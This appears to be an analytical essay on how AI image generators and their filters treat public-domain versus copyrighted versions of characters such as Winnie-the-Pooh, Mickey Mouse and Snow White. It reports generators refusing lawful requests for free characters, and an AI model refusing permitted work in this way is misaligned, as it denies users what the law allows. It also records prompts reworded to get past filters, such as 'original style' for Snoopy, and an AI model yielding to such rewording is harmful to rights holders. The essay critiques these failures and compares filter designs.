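In early 2024 ChatGPT, which then used DALL·E 3, drew Peter Pan for Tom's Hardware without using Disney's design, as an operator would want. But it refused to draw Mickey Mouse on copyright grounds, although his first version had just entered the public domain. Peter Pan had been in the public domain in the United States for decades, so the language model's training data probably covered his status, but Mickey's change of status may have come too late to be included.

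Adobe's software had a similar problem that January. In *Text to vector flags my prompt as a violation of guidelines* (2024), a thread on Adobe's forum, a user who had asked Illustrator for "Steamboat Willy" on a 1950s-style space rocket reported getting a warning about the words in the prompt. The user couldn't tell whether the filter had flagged the Disney character or the word "willy", which is British slang for a penis.

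When OpenAI tightened Sora 2 in October 2025, the app began refusing Steamboat Willie and Winnie-the-Pooh, according to 404 Media. It also refused the site's reporter's prompt for Dracula "hanging out in Paris," with a message about third-party content. Bram Stoker's vampire has long been in the public domain. Universal's 1931 film was still under copyright, but the prompt didn't mention it.

Two months later a columnist asked ChatGPT for a picture of Snow White fighting the seven dwarfs. His prompt didn't mention Disney, and the Brothers Grimm version, published in 1812, is free to use. MediaPost's *Snow White And The Seven Prompts* reported that ChatGPT refused because "Disney's Snow White is a trademarked, copyrighted character". Earlier messages may have influenced the answer, since it also referred to a licensing deal that the printed prompt doesn't mention. The columnist eventually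 got a picture from Sora, another OpenAI product, by asking for a "generic fairytale princess" in a blue and yellow dress, the colours of Disney's costume.

Google's block on Disney characters in February 2026 was no better at separating free versions of characters from protected ones. Gemini drew Mickey and Minnie for Haughton in what he called official Disney styles, but refused to draw Bambi, who comes from a 1920s novel that is out of copyright in the United States. Haughton also quotes Deadline's report that it got high-quality pictures of Winnie-the-Pooh, Elsa, Yoda and Iron Man. Elsa was blocked by the time Haughton tried her. Google may have blocked Pooh at the same time, but Haughton doesn't mention trying him.

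Google's tool refused when CNET described Mickey without naming him, as a cartoon mouse with big yellow shoes and red shorts with two white buttons, according to ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools* (2026). A request for Mickey by name succeeded in another test. Google may have changed the filter between the two tests, or the tool may check the finished picture, which can vary from one run to the next. CNET also found that Google's tools refused "Disney's version of Tinker Bell". A useful comparison would be a request for the Tinker Bell of J. M. Barrie's 1911 novel, a tiny fairy dressed in a skeleton leaf.

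These tests are all small. The Illustrator, Dracula and Snow White refusals each come from one person's attempts, and Haughton doesn't say how often he ran each prompt. The tests show that generators sometimes refuse free characters and sometimes draw protected versions of them, but not how often.

Chat models can often describe the distinction when asked directly. In Opper's *ミッキーマウス生成*, an online poll of 20 models about generating Mickey Mouse, 13 answered that users may generate the 1928 version but not the modern one. Grok 4.20 refused to help with any version of Mickey. The poll collected answers but no images, so it is poor evidence of what the models' image tools would do.

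OpenAI's safety reports for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't mention the public domain. A user whose request for Snow White fails can't tell from the reports whether OpenAI decided to block the character or the chat model made a mistake.

### The pull towards the famous version

Removing the filters wouldn't reliably give users the original Pooh. Suppose that 95 of every 100 training pictures captioned "Winnie-the-Pooh" show Disney's bear and five show E. H. Shepard's. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is surely real. A model that copied those proportions would draw Shepard's bear about once in 20 attempts. Guidance exaggerates the features that a prompt adds to an image compared with an empty prompt. It probably makes Shepard's bear even rarer, because Disney's red shirt and smooth yellow outline most strongly mark a picture as Pooh.

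Adding "as in the 1926 book" to the prompt helps only if the training captions connect those words with Shepard's drawings. Some will, but others will come from news articles about the book's copyright that were illustrated with Disney's bear. A model might also treat "1926" as a style and draw the Disney bear in faded ink.

The model has probably learned Shepard's original Pooh too, since there are surely more than a few hundred pictures of him online. But it is hard to get the model to produce him using a name it mostly associates with a different version.

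Pictures under free licences, such as the photographs used to train the CommonCanvas model that Alkhatib and colleagues tested, probably have the same imbalance. People photograph toys, costumes and theme park statues, nearly all of which show the modern mouse.

Just after *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain, the French AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais adapted Stable Diffusion XL to draw Mickey, Minnie and Pete as they appeared in their 1928 cartoons, Cartoon Brew reported. The extra training used 96 stills: 40 from *The Gallopin' Gaucho*, 34 from *Steamboat Willie* and 22 from *Plane Crazy*. Writing as Pclanglais in *Mickey-1928*, he warned that users should check whether the pictures matched the public-domain design. Stable Diffusion XL had already learned the modern Mickey, and 96 stills may not have been enough to override that design.

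The stills from *The Gallopin' Gaucho* were in colour, but Disney made the cartoon in black and white, so somebody must have added the colours later. The added colours may be too trivial for copyright protection, but a developer who wants a model based only on 1928 material would do better to start from the original film.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often current generators draw the later version of a character when a user asks for the original. A tester could easily measure this by making 100 pictures from "Winnie-the-Pooh" and 100 from "Winnie-the-Pooh as in the 1926 book", then asking people who know both versions to sort them.

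### The 1926 Pooh under four designs

A user in Ohio can lawfully request "Winnie-the-Pooh as in the 1926 book", so a good generator would draw Shepard's bear. The table compares four designs an operator might use.

| Design | What the user probably gets | Needless refusal | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name block | A refusal | Every request that names the 1926 bear | Disney's bear, if the user describes him without the name |
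| Rewriting to the original features | A toy bear that may or may not look like Pooh | Few | Disney's bear, if the description evokes him |
| Output check against later features | The 1926 bear, or a refusal after a wait | Free pictures that share a feature with the later version | Later features that nobody listed |
| Licence from Disney | Disney's bear | The 1926 bear, if the filter accepts only approved versions | Unapproved versions that the filter mistakes for approved ones |

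An exception to the name block for prompts that mention the original would be unreliable, because users would soon learn the right words and "original" has no fixed meaning. In October 2025, ChatGPT produced Snoopy after the prompt was changed slightly to ask for him "in his original style", according to Futurism's *Cartoonishly Evil*. Snoopy first appeared in 1950, so even his original version is under copyright. A filter that accepts the user's choice of version also needs data on which versions are free, and the picture still has to be checked.

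In prompt rewriting, a language model replaces the character's name with features from the book, for example "a pen-and-ink drawing of a small, stout toy bear without clothes, reaching into a honey jar". This description is accurate, but apart from the missing shirt, it also fits Disney's bear. In He and colleagues' tests, even the nameless descriptions that the text encoder placed furthest from the characters' names produced 16 of the 50 characters. Rewording alone can't guarantee that the image generator will avoid Disney's bear.

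A negative prompt should help if it lists only the later features, such as "red shirt, smooth yellow fur, thick animation outline". The usual negative prompt contains the character's name, which would push the model away from both versions of the bear.

The newer Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web before it draws, so it could look up Shepard's illustrations of Pooh instead of relying on what it associates with the name. OpenAI doesn't say that it uses the search for this, and a search for Pooh would also find many pictures of Disney's version.

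The third design checks the finished picture. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 suggest that this has a general advantage over checking the prompt. In standard mode, the picture check caught 87.3 per cent of 685 forbidden images, and the prompt check caught 77.2 per cent. But the test covered OpenAI's safety policies, and distinguishing the free version of Pooh from the protected one takes finer judgement than spotting gore.

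An ordinary character filter would do badly at it, because it measures only how much a picture looks like Disney's bear, and so does Shepard's. The operator could compare the picture with both versions and subtract:

margin = similarity to the later version − similarity to the original

| Picture (invented scores) | Similarity to Disney's bear | Similarity to Shepard's bear | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
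| Ink drawing of a bear without clothes | 0.78 | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| Yellow bear in a red shirt | 0.93 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| Smooth yellow bear without a shirt | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.02 |

A filter that blocked everything above 0.75 on the first score would refuse all three images, while one that blocked positive margins would allow the ink drawing. The method can't settle cases like the third bear, which has Disney's outline but no shirt, as in the book. A low margin also doesn't make a picture lawful, because a picture that contains a lot of Disney's protected expression and a lot of Shepard's can get similar scores for both.

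The output check would also need the user's location. Shepard's drawings stay under copyright in Britain until 2047, so a picture that passes the check for a user in the United States may infringe copyright in Britain.

A generator licensed by Disney can draw Disney's Pooh well, but a user who wants Shepard's free version may be unable to get it, even though the product advertises Pooh. The operator has to keep to versions that Disney approved, and if its output filter enforces that strictly, the filter will reject Shepard's Pooh for not matching any of them.

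Combining the second and third options is probably best. The generator would rewrite the request to describe the original features, compare the result with both versions, and try again a couple of times before refusing. This takes more work than a name block because it needs reference pictures of each version and sometimes several attempts.

### A request that mixes old and new

A harder request is "the Steamboat Willie mouse in a wizard's hat, with enchanted brooms carrying water". The 1928 mouse and the hat are free to use, and the broom that fetches water comes from a 1797 poem by Goethe. But anyone who knows *Fantasia* will think of its Mickey, whose costume is protected until 2036.

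A check that looks at features one at a time will block a harmless picture of a mouse in a wizard's hat at a Halloween party if its list includes such hats, and may allow a picture that copies the whole *Fantasia* scene if it doesn't. Combining public-domain elements can still infringe copyright, as the makers of the Dorothy shirt found when they combined two from Oz.

The model may also add details the user didn't request. Pictures of Mickey with a wizard's hat and brooms are overwhelmingly from *Fantasia*, so the model is likely to include the red robe, the stars on the hat and the modern face. The operator should steer the model away from that imagery beforehand, then compare the whole picture with stills from the film. The generator could keep the 1928 mouse in black and white, give him a plain hat and an apron, and list the changes for the user. No court seems to have ruled on such a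 picture. The plain version seems much easier to defend than one with the robe and stars, but brooms marching with buckets might still pose a legal risk.

### A user's own new version

Some users want a new version of a character rather than the original or the famous one. *Winnie-the-Pooh: Blood and Honey* turned the bear into a killer, and Fortune (2024) reported on a sequel, a third film and a planned "Poohniverse" that would add Bambi and Pinocchio. A small film-maker might well use a generator to design a similar monster. A block on the character's name would stop her from starting, although the end of copyright permits this kind of reuse.

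Rules other than copyright may also block a user's request. ChatGPT drew Peter Pan for Tom's Hardware but refused to draw him smoking, partly because he is a character aimed at children. An operator can reasonably decline to produce such pictures, but it should tell the user that it is applying a content rule. Calling the rule copyright protection misleads the user about what she may do elsewhere.

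Tests made for studios can also blur the distinction between free and protected versions. VN.ai, a start-up that checks generators for infringement, also scores "brand safety", or how often a generator puts famous characters in scenes of violence or drug use. Midjourney did this in 37 per cent of text prompts, according to Фильм Про. Disney has good grounds to object when the character is Darth Vader, but no copyright gives anyone control over the reputation of the 1926 Pooh. An operator that used such a score to tune its filters could end up protecting that Pooh anyway.

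If the film-maker uploads her own sketch, the generator must distinguish a third version of Pooh from the free and protected ones. When asked to show the bear from behind, a model may revert to the version it learned best and add a red shirt. Comparing the result with both her sketch and Disney's bear would catch some of these errors.

She may not own the generated image. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office refused to register a picture that Ankit Sahni had made by giving an AI tool his own photograph of a sunset and asking for elements of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Office found that he hadn't had enough creative control over the result. If the same reasoning applied to her monster, rivals could copy the generated parts, though she would still own her hand-drawn sketch.

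A new version with its own copyright adds another entry to the operator's list. The designers of the *Blood and Honey* Pooh may own their additions, just as Disney owns its additions. An output check trained only on Disney's bear would miss copies of the *Blood and Honey* version.

### The licence gap

The owner of a later version of a character can license its trademarks and what it added, but not the original, which it doesn't own. However, operators are likely to organise their software by name, with a single entry for "Winnie-the-Pooh" that lists one owner. That entry would give Disney control over the 1926 bear as well, even if neither Disney nor the operator intended this.

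Owners have a reason to encourage generators to block a character's whole name, even when an early version is free. In *The Betty Boop Character Copyright*, Fleischer Studios accepts that the 1930 cartoon *Dizzy Dishes* is free, but describes the woman in it as only a "precursor" to Betty Boop. In its *fact check 2026*, the studio says it is "actually not true" that Betty Boop entered the public domain. An engineer who reads that would probably block the whole name.

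Duke University took the opposite view, explaining that trademarks don't stop people from using a character in a new creative work "clearly unaffiliated with the rights owners", as quoted in Slashdot's *Fleischer Studios Criticized for Claiming Betty Boop is Not Public Domain*. An operator that wanted to be fair could list the free and protected versions of Betty Boop separately and identify the free one by her long dog's ears.

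*© Plug-in Authorization for Human Content Copyright Protection in Text-to-Image Model* (2024) proposes removing characters from a model and putting each one into a separate add-on that the character's owner could license. In one demonstration, the basic model lost the ability to draw pictures themed on Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader, and the add-ons restored it. This would be a good way to enforce a licence for Vader, but it would also require users to get Disney's add-on to draw the version of Mickey that Disney no longer owns.

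If Disney licensed Pooh on terms like those it announced with OpenAI, a generator couldn't show him drinking wine or meeting another company's character, and a filter that worked by name would apply the same rules to Milne's public-domain bear. Any fee per picture would apply to both versions, and the generator would stop producing both when the contract ended.

A contract can prevent most of this. It could define the licensed character by reference pictures, state that the operator may draw earlier free versions without payment or approval, and limit the fee to pictures that match the licensed version. Disney might accept such terms for the 1926 Pooh, since few customers confuse him with Disney's own. It would have more reason to resist them for Mickey, whose 1928 version also appears in its logo.

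### Whether to block the whole name

Blocking every version of a character takes little work. To allow the free versions and block the protected ones, an operator needs dated lists of the character's features, reference pictures and different rules for different countries. For most characters, hardly any users will ask for the original version.

Refusing is also legally safer, since users rarely sue over a refusal. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder expected Mickey's first free version to test boundaries of copyright and trademark law that courts hadn't yet explored at that level. She called it "almost a certainty" that people would use him in ways that infringe trademarks (CU Boulder, 2024). The people who answered the Illustrator user gave similar reasons. One pointed out that Disney has used *Steamboat Willie* in its animation studio's logo since 2007. Another wrote that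 the character was still protected in the EU. That may be too sweeping, but an operator with users in the EU's 27 countries would have to check.

The argument against such blocking is that copyright is temporary, and a private filter can make it permanent in practice. The public is supposed to be free to use a character after 95 years. If the few companies whose tools make most generated pictures all block Pooh's name, people can't use the most convenient tools to draw him, even though the law allows it. Nobody voted for that restriction or can appeal against it. People can still draw Pooh by hand or run an open model at home, so the filter is much less restrictive than a legal ban, but it most affects those who can do neither.

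Cost is a good reason not to distinguish free from protected versions of obscure characters, but it is a weak one for Pooh, Mickey, Snow White and Dracula. A list of the 50 most requested free characters would cover much of the demand, and a lawyer and an artist might need a few weeks a year to keep it up to date. That is a small expense for a company whose users make billions of pictures. It is harder to justify for a start-up with a birthday-card app, though the start-up could use a shared list if somebody published one.

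Trademark is a poor reason to refuse every picture, since most users aren't selling anything under Disney's name. Differences in copyright law justify blocking Shepard's Pooh in Britain, but not in the United States. An operator that still prefers to block everything could at least write an honest refusal, such as "An early version of this character is free to use in your country, but we don't currently offer it."
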